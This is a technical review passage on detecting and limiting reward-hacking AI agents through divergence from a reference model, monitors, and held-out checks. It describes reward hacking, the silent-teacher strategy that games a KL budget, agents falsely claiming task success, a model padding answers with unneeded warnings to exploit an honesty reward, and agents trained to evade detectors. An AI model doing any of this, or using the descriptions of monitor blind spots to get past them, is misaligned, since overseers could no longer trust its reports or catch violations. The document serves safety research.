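The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight.

Their main example is a policy that gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy becomes slightly more likely to give a slightly smaller dose. Its distribution over doses is close to the reference policy's at any one moment, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

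A simpler example shows the size of this effect. Suppose a level goes up or down by one at each step. The reference policy raises it with probability 0.50 and the agent with probability 0.55, a divergence of 0.005 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the reference policy's level is typically within about 32 of where it started, while the agent's is typically about 100 above its starting point. A monitor that compared actions one step at a time would detect almost no difference, even though the agent's final level is about three standard deviations from normal.

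### Chi-squared and KL divergence

Laidlaw and colleagues also replace KL divergence with chi-squared divergence:

χ²(μ||μ_ref) = the mean of μ(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) − 1 over the agent's own states and actions.

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly than chi-squared divergence when the agent does something the reference policy almost never does. Suppose the agent spends 2% of its time in a state where the reference policy spends 0.001%. If we group all other states together, the KL divergence between the two policies is 0.13 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 40. If the reference policy's share is ten times smaller, the KL divergence rises only to 0.18 nats, but the chi-squared divergence rises to 400.

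Chi-squared divergence also gives a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the states and actions of the reference policy. If each gain over the reference policy is measured in standard deviations of that reward, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

If r is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If the divergence is 4 instead, the bound is −0.25, so the policy could be worse than the reference.

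The guarantee holds only if the agent never enters a state that the reference policy never enters. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) explain in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that the correlation does not limit the true reward in such states, so the reward could be arbitrarily bad there. They train policies against the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. Across five environments, these policies had better worst-case results than policies trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty.

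### Results as a training penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their measure by subtracting it from the proxy reward during training, much as developers use a KL penalty. The table shows the true reward the trained policies earned. Higher is better, and the units differ between columns.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
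| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

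Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than the reference policy. Penalties on actions prevented this but brought no real improvement over the reference policy in the pandemic and glucose simulations. Penalties on occupancy improved on the reference policy in all four simulations where the two kinds of penalty differ. In the glucose simulation, switching from actions to occupancy mattered far more than switching from KL to chi-squared. In the pandemic simulation, even the best occupancy penalty achieved only a small part of the improvement available from training on the true reward.

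The chatbot experiment has no separate occupancy results because the chatbot gives one response and stops. Its response does not affect which prompt comes next, so the two kinds of penalty are the same. An agent that uses tools changes its future situations with every step. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the difference between the penalties to matter for such agents, though they did not test any.

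### From a penalty to a detector

A detector can use the method for estimating occupancy with little change. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's. If the training data contains equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds estimate the ratio μ/μ_ref. Odds of 20 to 1 for a given state and action mean that the agent is in that state, taking that action, about 20 times as often as the reference policy. A builder can train this classifier from logs alone, without either model's token probabilities.

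Deciding what counts as a state is harder. A simulated patient's state can include a glucose level, but every transcript of a language-model agent is different, so a classifier given full transcripts might tell the two policies apart by their punctuation. The builder has to choose a summary of the transcript that reflects the consequences of the agent's actions, such as which files it has opened, what permissions it holds, how much money it has spent and which outside services it has contacted. The classifier will miss any misbehavior that doesn't change this summary.

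Chi-squared divergence is less suited to detection than to training. In the rare-state example, a tenfold error in estimating the reference policy's share would change the result from 40 to 400. The logarithm of the ratio is much more stable, and a reviewer can already use it to see which states are unusual.

The results in the table do not carry over to detection either. A penalty works through its average effect over many training runs, so it can tolerate noise that would make a judgment about a single run unreliable. The table also shows, for each type of penalty, the weight that gave the highest true reward, but someone setting an alarm threshold usually cannot measure the true reward, which is why they want a detector.

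The guarantee also works in only one direction. A low divergence combined with a large proxy gain is evidence that an agent has improved. A high divergence is not evidence of harm, because an agent may have to abandon the reference policy's habits to do better. (A low divergence without that gain is weaker reassurance than it seems, for reasons covered in "What a reward-seeking agent can do while staying close to the reference model".)

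*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) points out that keeping a policy close to a safe reference can block legitimate improvement as well as reward hacking. The penalty for diverging from the reference has to be weak enough that a good policy scores higher than one that has stopped learning, and strong enough that the good policy also scores higher than one that exploits the reward. If an exploit earns a lot of proxy reward for little extra divergence, there may be no penalty weight that achieves both, and a detector based on distance from the reference would have trouble detecting the same exploit.

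### Log-probabilities of a computer-use agent

Researchers have recently tested several kinds of monitor on language-model agents. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) used agents that operate a desktop computer, on 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. The main agent, built on qwen3.7-plus, fully solved 290 tasks and ended 64 of its 71 failures by claiming success. Kumar and colleagues found no sign of deliberate deception, so their results concern honest mistakes, which may be easier or harder to detect than deviation that serves a goal.

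They also ran a weaker open model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, on their own hardware, which gave them access to its token probabilities. Of its 214 claims of success, 118 were false. The best score based on log-probabilities distinguished false claims from true ones with an AUROC of 0.687, and several signals based only on the agent's behavior did better. For the main agent, log-probabilities predicted failure no better than the length of the run.

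These probabilities came from the agent itself, so the expected log-loss was the agent's entropy, without the divergence term that a separate reference model would add. Kumar and colleagues were therefore testing whether an agent's uncertainty indicates that it is failing. An agent that is confident but wrong scores low on this test, even though a reference model might assign its actions low probability. There seems to be little published evidence on how well a separate pretrained model would do on runs like these.

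### Behavioral signals

Two of CURA's behavioral signals resemble a reference model, but a much simpler one than a language model. For each type of action, Kumar and colleagues fitted bell curves to four measurements from successful runs: how much the screen changed, how long the step took, how many tokens the agent wrote and how long its reasoning was. They then computed how improbable each new step was under those curves. A second model, also fitted to successful runs, predicted the next screenshot, and the size of its error measured how unexpected the actual screenshot was.

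The table shows how well single signals predicted the main agent's failures.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Total tokens written | 0.802 |
| Most improbable step, from the four measurements | 0.788 |
| Rate of phrases such as "going in circles" in the reasoning | 0.760 |
| Largest error in predicting the next screenshot | 0.741 |
| Average improbability of a step | 0.714 |
| Number of steps | 0.702 |

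The most improbable step was more informative than the average over all steps, as expected if averaging hides brief anomalies. But the token count beat every other individual signal. A combination of eight signals scored 0.828, but its lead over the token count was not statistically significant.

The combination helped more during a run, when there is still time to intervene. Kumar and colleagues kept a CUSUM, the kind of running total that Alshaalan and Rodrigues used to find fluent suffixes. They set the alarm threshold on successful runs so that, with 95% confidence, at most 10% of such runs would trigger a false alarm. On the runs used to set it, the alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end, with false alarms on 6.6% of successes. In tests on held-out successes, it caught 41% of failures, compared with 34% for alarms based on tokens or steps alone. With a stricter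 limit of 5%, the token count caught slightly more failures than the combination, 27% against 24%.

Detection depended on failures being slow and messy. The alarm caught 17 of 28 failures on tasks involving several applications but none of the five in the media player and word processor. In one document-editing task, the agent based its plan on wrong assumptions about style and carried it out without any irregularity. Given the right content, the same agent completed the task almost perfectly, and nothing in its behavior distinguished the two runs. A capable agent that competently pursued the wrong goal would probably be just as hard to detect.

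The signals also depended on the agent. The weaker model tended to fail by repeating itself, sometimes writing identical thoughts at consecutive steps. A reference model would soon give such repetition a very low log-loss. The main agent's failures looked cleaner, and the amount it wrote was a better clue to them. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the main agent's planner with a stronger model, the false-alarm rate at the old threshold tripled.

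### Baselines that ignore what the agent did

Token count is a strong predictor of failure, which can mislead anyone testing a likelihood detector. If failed runs are longer, total log-loss will predict failure even when nothing about the agent's actions is unusual.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measured how well such simple rules work. The agents served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In the main test, only 64 of 660 runs succeeded.

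| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Distance of the agent's text from successful runs | 0.551 |
| Distance of the agent's internal activations from successful runs | 0.787 |
| Judgment of another language model, Mistral 24B | 0.433 |

The activation score compares each step of a run with the mean and spread of each activation over successful runs, then uses the most distant step. It detected failures better than transcript length did, but part of that advantage came from length itself. With the effect of length removed statistically, its AUROC was 0.679. On failures without any tool error, it was 0.624.

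Run length did not predict failure consistently. Its AUROC was 0.740 on the airline tasks, where the agent worked longer before giving up, and 0.456 on the shop tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter. Run length could therefore make a detector look good or useless if it were tested on only one of the two.

The text score had a similar weakness. In a smaller test, its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different model played the customer, even though it used only the agent's side of the conversation. An agent's replies depend on what other parties write, so leaving those parties' tokens out of a score does not remove their influence.

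Simple rules can also appear to find the step where a run went wrong. On three sets of runs, a rule that always named the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time. In most of these failures the agent gave up, and by convention the label marked the point where it did. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failures, only 66 contained a step that had made the goal unreachable. Where an agent more often failed by doing something harmful, the rule was right only 15% of the time. A log-loss score that tends to peak at the end of a run could appear accurate for the same reason as the last-step rule.

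Even the activation score would produce mostly false alarms in a reliable system. If it flagged 10% of successful runs, a quarter of its alarms would be real at a 5% failure rate, and 6% would be real at a 1% failure rate. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

### Learning what a whole run should look like

Another approach is to train a model on examples of good and bad runs. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with expert runs in areas such as coding, mathematics and web navigation. They inserted an error in the middle of each run and had a language model continue from there. The errors included faulty reasoning, pointless detours, and carrying on after a task was finished or had become impossible. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognize bad runs and identify the first wrong step.

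The fine-tuned model had an average F1 of 81.8% over normal and anomalous runs, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. It identified the faulty step and described the error 53.8% of the time, while no model without this training did both more than 9.1% of the time. Some of this ability carried over to new kinds of task. A model trained without tasks in simulated physical environments had an F1 of 83.1% on them, but found the faulty step only 38.3% of the time.

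Planted errors may be easier to recognize than real ones. The continuation came from a different source than the original run, so the detector could have learned to notice a change in style. Runs with detours are also longer than the originals by design. The published comparison covers only untrained language models, so it does not rule out fairly good results from a rule based on run length.

*TraceAegis* learns only from normal runs, so its training data contains no planted errors. Its detector extracts the usual order of tool calls from logs, and a language model summarizes when each sequence makes sense, for example that knee pain leads to an orthopedic referral. In effect, the detector is a reference model that assigns zero probability to any order of tool calls it has not seen. On simulated agents for clinic referrals and company purchasing, its F1 ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, depending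 on the language model. The same language models alone scored between 0.51 and 0.87.

In the exercise at the technology company, the detector caught 132 of 140 planted anomalies of order or content. This detection rate doesn't measure how often the detector would also flag normal runs. The agent followed a fixed sequence of five stages, but a general coding agent can do the same job in many legitimate orders. A detector that treats every new order as an anomaly could raise far too many alarms.

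### Judging the run by its meaning

Some misbehavior is easier to detect by reading the run than by measuring how unusual it is. In *RH-Detect* (2026), which tests language models as judges of reward hacking, three models had an AUROC of about 0.96 across all the benchmark's data sources combined, though Grok's score excludes one source and so is not directly comparable. The weakest judge, GPT-5 Nano, had an AUROC of 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of acceptable cases at the standard threshold. Combining sources can inflate AUROC, because a judge gets credit for ranking an obvious hack from one source above an obviously harmless case from another.

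These scores are much higher than the Polynomaly detectors' scores, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. They are also higher than Mistral's 0.433 on the customer-service runs. Part of that gap may be due to Mistral being a weaker model, and part may be due to missing evidence. Success in those runs depended on the final contents of a database, and a successful conversation could end with the same hand-off to a human as a failed one, so a monitor has to check the database in such cases.

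## What a reward-seeking agent can do while staying close to the reference model

An agent with a small KL(agent||reference) can't often do things that the reference model almost rules out. This limits harm only if the reference model assigns very little probability to harmful behavior. Base models learn by imitating text that people wrote, and Cohen and colleagues argue that an imitator must assign some probability to behavior those people would never show. An agent rewarded for such behavior can show it often while keeping its total divergence small.

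### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Suppose a company's trusted operators never delete a backup, but a model trained on their finite logs still gives deletion a probability of 0.5% at each decision. KL(operators||model) is −ln 0.995, or about 0.005 nats, so the model imitates the operators closely. An agent that matches the model exactly, and so deletes 0.5% of the time, has a KL(agent||model) of zero. But KL(agent||operators) is infinite, because the agent does something the operators never do. Over 200 decisions, it has a 63% chance of deleting at least one backup.

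Cohen and colleagues use a counterexample of this form to show that an agent can stay close to a model that imitates people without staying close to the people themselves. Training on people's text lowers KL(people||model), which is large when the model gives too little probability to things people do. This divergence barely increases when the model gives a little probability to things people never do. Safety depends on KL(agent||people), which nobody can compute.

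### The theorem

The theorem is about an ideal predictor, ξ, which is a weighted mixture of all computer programs that predict sequences of actions and observations. A program of n bits starts with weight 2^−n, so shorter programs count for more, and programs that predict well gain weight as data arrives. This scheme is called Solomonoff induction. The mixture imitates trusted people because they took the first actions in the sequence.

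Let U be the quantity the agent maximizes, and let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now. K(·) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. For any target value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π whose expected U exceeds v and for which

KL(π||ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) bits.

The constant d is the length of some fixed code, mainly for planning. The last term involves the probability that the predictor gave to everything that has happened so far, which the planning code needs in order to know when to stop searching. (The published bound divides the right side by log 2, but the proof supports this tighter version.)

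For each program s in the mixture, the proof constructs a program s′ that makes the same predictions as s until E happens, then searches for a policy π worth more than v and follows it. The extra code takes at most Δ bits, where Δ is the right side of the bound, so s′ starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of s. Because E has never happened, s and s′ have made identical predictions, and past data has not changed the ratio of their weights. Programs with at least 2^−Δ of the mixture's weight therefore predict that the people will switch to π after E, so the mixture gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that π gives it.

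If Δ is 100 bits, the policy's total divergence is at most 69 nats, however long it runs. Over a million actions, that averages at most 0.00007 nats per action.

Training the imitator on more trusted actions barely helps. The number of actions it has seen affects the bound only because new events become harder to describe once the simple ones have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The event can be as trivial as reaching a round-numbered time step. An agent that doesn't need to act urgently can copy the reference model exactly until the event occurs, without adding any divergence.

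The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would find it or that it would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues base their case for harm on a separate argument that an agent can get nearly the maximum reward permanently only by taking control of how people assign reward.

### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open base model. Mixtral was the reference model and also played a student in a written conversation with an RL agent, which played the teacher. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on how positive a sentiment classifier rated the reply. An episode ended at 256 tokens, counting both sides.

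An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning. The researchers therefore built a limit of 10 or 20 nats of KL per episode into the agent's network, which set the fraction of the remaining amount to use on each token.

The classifier treated an empty reply as neutral, which earned 0.5, so many empty replies can earn more than a few warm ones. For example, 20 empty replies earn 10 points, while five warm replies at 0.95 earn 4.75.

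With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it early on to establish a pattern in which the teacher and student both said nothing. After a few blank turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so continuing the pattern used little of the remaining budget. The agent also switched once from double to single line spacing, which fit more turns into the episode. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it still used almost all of the budget to move toward silence, with moderate success.

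GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred each side, with margins of error of about 5 percentage points or less.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% to 11.3% | 96.0% to 4.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% to 15.3% | 71.0% to 29.0% |
| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% to 17.7% | 85.7% to 14.3% |

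The researchers then retrained the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence from Mixtral per token. Even so, empty turns were about as frequent as before with the 10-nat budget and more frequent with the 20-nat budget, because a larger part of each episode came after the switch.

They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others. The results therefore show what an agent can do once it has learned a good strategy, not how often training produces one.

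The silent strategy is simple, as the theory predicts, but its simplicity does not come from maximizing reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument remains untested. They also doubt that even one in 22,000 (about e^10) real teaching conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing. If they are right, the agent is further from real teachers than from Mixtral. Their guess about teachers is reasonable, but Mixtral's training text probably also contains blank templates and damaged transcripts, which would make silence less unusual in that text.

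### Are real models as open-minded as the theory assumes?

Solomonoff induction is impossible to run, and a language model is at best a rough approximation of it. Cohen and colleagues argue that a failure of Solomonoff induction should still worry anyone building ever more careful predictors, because it represents extremely careful, open-minded reasoning.

Some neural imitators spread their probability much less widely in unfamiliar situations. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to imitate experts on simulated robot tasks, such as manipulating a door with a robotic hand. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the networks' predicted variance collapsed almost to zero, when it should have grown. An imitator like this gives very little probability to anything but its guess, so a KL limit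 would block the simple strategies that the theorem describes. The limit would also block sensible actions wherever the guess was poor, and a detector built on the imitator would raise false alarms there.

These networks predicted continuous movements from a small number of demonstrations, so the result may not apply to language models. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) shows that the best policy under a KL(policy||reference) penalty never takes an action that the reference model gives zero probability. This excludes almost nothing for a language model, which normally gives every token some probability.

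One commenter in a forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper compared the silent teacher to an adversarial image, in which a change too small to notice makes a classifier fail. In both cases, an optimizer searches a small region around normal data for the point where a flawed score is highest. No one seems to have published a repeat of the teacher experiment with a current model, so it is unknown how well the result applies to more capable agents.

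### What a detector would see

A shift of 10 nats is 0.04 nats per token over 256 tokens, and 0.02 over 512. If the log-loss of ordinary tokens varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats, the total over 256 tokens has a standard deviation of 32 nats, so a shift of 10 is well within ordinary variation.

A tester who knows the agent's own distribution can do much better. When the agent wrote the transcript, the log-likelihood ratio is 10 nats on average, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 22,000 to 1. Even if the agent had written only one transcript in 10,000 and Mixtral the rest, that much evidence would favor the agent as the author by about 2 to 1. At 20 nats, the likelihood ratio is about 485 million to 1. The general bound on error rates would allow an almost perfect test at 10 nats, though it doesn't guarantee one. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to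 consider total divergence rather than divergence per token, and the same advice applies to anyone building a detector.

Total log-loss alone is not enough to detect a reward-seeking agent. In the teacher experiment it would probably fall, because silence is predictable, so a detector would have to flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. An agent that pursued a bad goal with a normal amount of variety could pass even that test.

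Most of the evidence comes from the agent's switch to blank turns. A monitor that scored only the second half of the transcript would find little, because the blank turns already in the context make another blank turn likely. Scoring each reply with only the original task as context avoids this problem. Keeping a running total of the log-ratio from the start of the transcript also helps, because the total includes the evidence from the switch.

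Training can also concentrate the change in the final answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) analyzes a form of RL without answer keys, in which a model is rewarded for agreeing with the most common answer among its own attempts. The reward depends only on the answer, but the KL penalty adds up over every token that changes. Changing only the answer can therefore gain a lot of reward while adding little to the penalty. This argument identifies the incentive but doesn't establish how far a real training run would follow it.

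*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) warns that the variance of a summed log-ratio grows with the length of the text, which makes the sum a poor training signal for long reasoning. This variance also makes it a poor detection signal when most of the divergence is harmless. When the differences per token are small, the variance of the sum is about twice its mean. If legitimate fine-tuning contributes 300 nats to a run, the sum has a standard deviation of about 24 nats, and another 10 nats from a bad strategy would be hard to detect. A reference model fine-tuned on checked transcripts of the same agent would remove much of the 300 nats.

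A commenter on the forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the KL term mostly acts on sentences, preventing gibberish but having little effect on long-term plans, so a model can write fluent paragraphs that lead naturally to reward hacking. The commenter who compared the silent teacher to adversarial images proposed checking outputs at several scales, including a summary of the whole text. "The teacher never spoke" is a strange summary even if each blank line is likely. Nobody in that discussion had tested whether a reference model would give such summaries a low probability, and the result would depend on what the summarizer left out.

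### How much reward a given divergence can buy

Earlier experiments had measured what happens as a model moves away from its starting point in pursuit of an imperfect reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human raters. They called its scores the gold reward and trained smaller models, the proxies, to predict its preferences. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked the gold reward R as a function of d, the square root of KL(policy||initial policy). Two formulas fit the results:

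best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. With both methods, the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls. For best-of-n with α at 1 and β at 0.2, the gold reward would peak at 6.25 nats and return to its starting level at 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

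Best-of-60,000 therefore has the same divergence as the weaker silent teacher, and it is particularly hard for likelihood detectors to catch because the initial model wrote every response that the program kept. With that model as the reference, log-loss looks ordinary unless the proxy favors unusual wording. To notice anything odd, a tester would have to know the proxy and see that every response ranked near the top of thousands.

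Gao and colleagues also found that RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They warn against using KL to compare training methods, because a small, well-targeted change can greatly alter behavior, while other changes add divergence without affecting reward. A limit in nats that is safe for one training method may therefore be wrong for another.

In their setup, a KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. At a given divergence from the reference model, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold reward. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Some developers now omit the penalty, and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that it may be unnecessary when a program can check the answers directly. An auditor of a model trained without the penalty has to measure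 the divergence, because training did not explicitly limit it.

The same pattern appears in methods that learn from preferences without training a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula fits them well, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reaches the compatible theoretical conclusion that stronger selection is better when the proxy is accurate, but some intermediate strength is best when it is not.

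A recent study asks how much divergence a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the value of each response as an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the proxy learned from M comparisons and the policy's divergence is at most K nats, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

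where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond about log(pM) nats, further divergence can't improve this bound, and it risks fitting the proxy's errors. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only 2.3 more nats.

Tests of the dependence on M used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the peak gold reward, compared with 57.1% for M itself. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, which is too close to 99.2% to distinguish the two. With the larger proxies and noiseless labels, the results favored the square root.

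Aouad et al. and Cohen et al. both conclude that more data justifies only slightly more divergence from the reference model, but for different reasons. In Aouad et al.'s model, the constraint is that the data covers too few responses, and diverging too far wastes effort or lowers quality. No response in that model is catastrophic, so its divergence limit of log(pM) is a guide to good performance, not a safety threshold.

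### Rare, extreme rewards

An agent can get a very high average reward with almost no divergence from the reference model if a rare action is rewarded highly enough. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

Suppose the reference model's chance of getting a reward above x is 1/x². An agent can raise its average reward by roughly 10 or more by getting a reward above 1,000 in 1% of runs. The reference model gets such a reward once in a million runs, so the agent's divergence from it is 0.08 nats. The agent can achieve a similar increase with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats by getting a reward above a million in one run out of 100,000. If the extreme rewards come from errors in how the reward is measured, the agent's average true benefit may be no higher than the reference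 model's.

The rare run would have a log-likelihood ratio of about 16 nats, enough for a monitor that scores every run to flag it. Kwa and colleagues note that the same weakness affects KL divergence between occupancy measures.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two reward models and found that their rewards appeared to be light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. In a search for token sequences that one of the models scored highly, the best was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the reference model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The paper proves that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty can make true quality arbitrarily high. But it says that errors in practice are probably not independent, and that future rewards could be heavy-tailed. An agent rewarded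 for trading profits might be an example.

### Other ways to limit an agent

Other measures of distance are not necessarily safer than KL. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.01, an agent can, in 1% of runs, take an action that trusted people never take. A finite KL limit prevents the agent from taking any action that has zero probability under the reference. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are the ones that maximize the agent's objective, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the trusted people.

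An older proposal by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) limits how much more likely any action can become. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes her "quantilizer", which ranks actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the reference distribution (10 times for the top 10%), so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the reference's.

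This is stricter than a KL limit of the same size. A quantilizer's divergence is ln(1/q), so 10 nats corresponds to picking from the top one in 22,000. If the reference model gives an action a probability of one in a billion, the quantilizer would take it at most once in about 45,000 tries. An agent with only a KL limit of 10 nats could take that action half the time, with a divergence of 9.7 nats. A cap on the ratio is also easier to monitor, because a single run can exceed it, whereas KL is an average over runs.

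MIRI notes that quantilizers depend heavily on the reference distribution and do badly in repeated games. A quantilizer caps how many times more likely an outcome can be than under the reference distribution. The cap has to apply to whole runs, because picking from the top 10% at each of ten steps can make a sequence 10 billion times as likely. The theorem also applies to quantilizers whose cap is above 2^Δ. In its proof, the reward-maximizing policy makes each run at most 2^Δ times as likely as the imitator does, so such a cap allows that policy.

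Cohen and colleagues propose changing the reference model instead. Their "pessimistic" imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any still-plausible explanation of the people's behavior. Suppose three explanations of the operators' logs remain, with deletion probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0, and reading probabilities of 0.8, 0.99 and 1. The imitator deletes with probability 0, reads with probability 0.8, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability, 0.2.

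If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, this imitator never gives an action more probability than the people do. KL(agent||imitator) is then at least as large as KL(agent||people), so a limit on the first also limits the second. If the plausibility cutoff is low enough, the true explanation stays in the set with high probability. Requests for help also become rare, because the sum over all time of the cubed probability of asking is finite.

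Nobody can compute this imitator, and nobody has yet found a practical approximation. It could also hold back a very capable agent. In the forum discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another pointed out that people could reasonably reward a cure for malaria even if it required steps they would never have taken themselves.

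A builder could imitate the idea by scoring each output under several reference models and using the lowest probability. Cohen and colleagues consider ensembles a possible step forward, but are reluctant to rely on them where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations. Models pretrained on similar web text might all assign some probability to the same simple behavior. Using the lowest score would also cause false alarms whenever one model predicted competent work poorly.

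## Training a model against its own detector

If a developer adds a working detector's score to the reward to train away the behavior it flags, training strengthens anything that improves the score, including changes that merely hide the misbehavior. Fewer alarms are therefore less reliable evidence of better behavior than when the score is used only for measurement.

Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of its runs, and a detector flags 90% of those runs and 1% of the others, or 9.9% of all runs. After the developer trains the agent against the detector, the share of runs flagged drops to 1.9%. The agent may now take the shortcut in only 1% of runs, with the detector as sensitive as before, or it may take the shortcut as often as before, with the detector now flagging only 10% of those runs. The developer can't tell which is true from the share of runs flagged alone.

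### When hiding pays

*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes the incentives of an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some whenever an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Suppose success earns 1, and the agent succeeds 50% of the time if it follows the rules and 90% if it breaks them. If each detected violation subtracts 1, breaking the rules increases the agent's average reward whenever the chance of detection is below 40%. If the agent is caught half the time, breaking the rules lowers its average reward by 0.1, but if it learns to be caught only 20% of the time, breaking them raises it by 0.2.

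Raising the penalty for a detected violation to 4 would deter violations even at a detection rate just above 10%. But it would also quadruple what an agent that still breaks the rules gains from each reduction in the detection rate. Baum concludes that more training can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. This argument is about incentives, so it doesn't show how often agents learn to hide violations during training.

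Rewarding signs of good behavior can fail in the same way. While training Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic found that the model had learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model added many warnings and qualifications because they raised its score, according to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026). Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

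### Checks kept out of training

The developer needs a held-out check, one whose results never affect the reward, to tell whether training has removed the behavior or only its signs. For example, a check might catch 80% of runs with the shortcut and wrongly flag 2% of the others. If the agent takes the shortcut in 10% of runs before training, the check flags 9.8% of all runs. After training, it flags about 2.8% if the agent now takes the shortcut in only 1% of runs, but still 9.8% if the agent has only learned to evade the detector used in training. A few hundred runs are enough to distinguish these two outcomes.

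A held-out check works only if the training that defeated the first detector has not also defeated the check. A second reference model is a poor choice because it would probably miss the same anomalies as the first. A check on results is more independent. For a coding agent, it could run tests the agent has never seen, or compare the files the agent changed with those the task required.

The developer can also start with runs whose results show that the agent misbehaved, and measure how many of them a monitor catches from the reasoning alone. *Astra is hard to monitor* explains that OpenAI uses this kind of recall rate to measure how much of GPT-6 Astra's misbehavior is visible in its reasoning. If recall falls while the misbehavior continues, the reasoning has come to show fewer signs of it.

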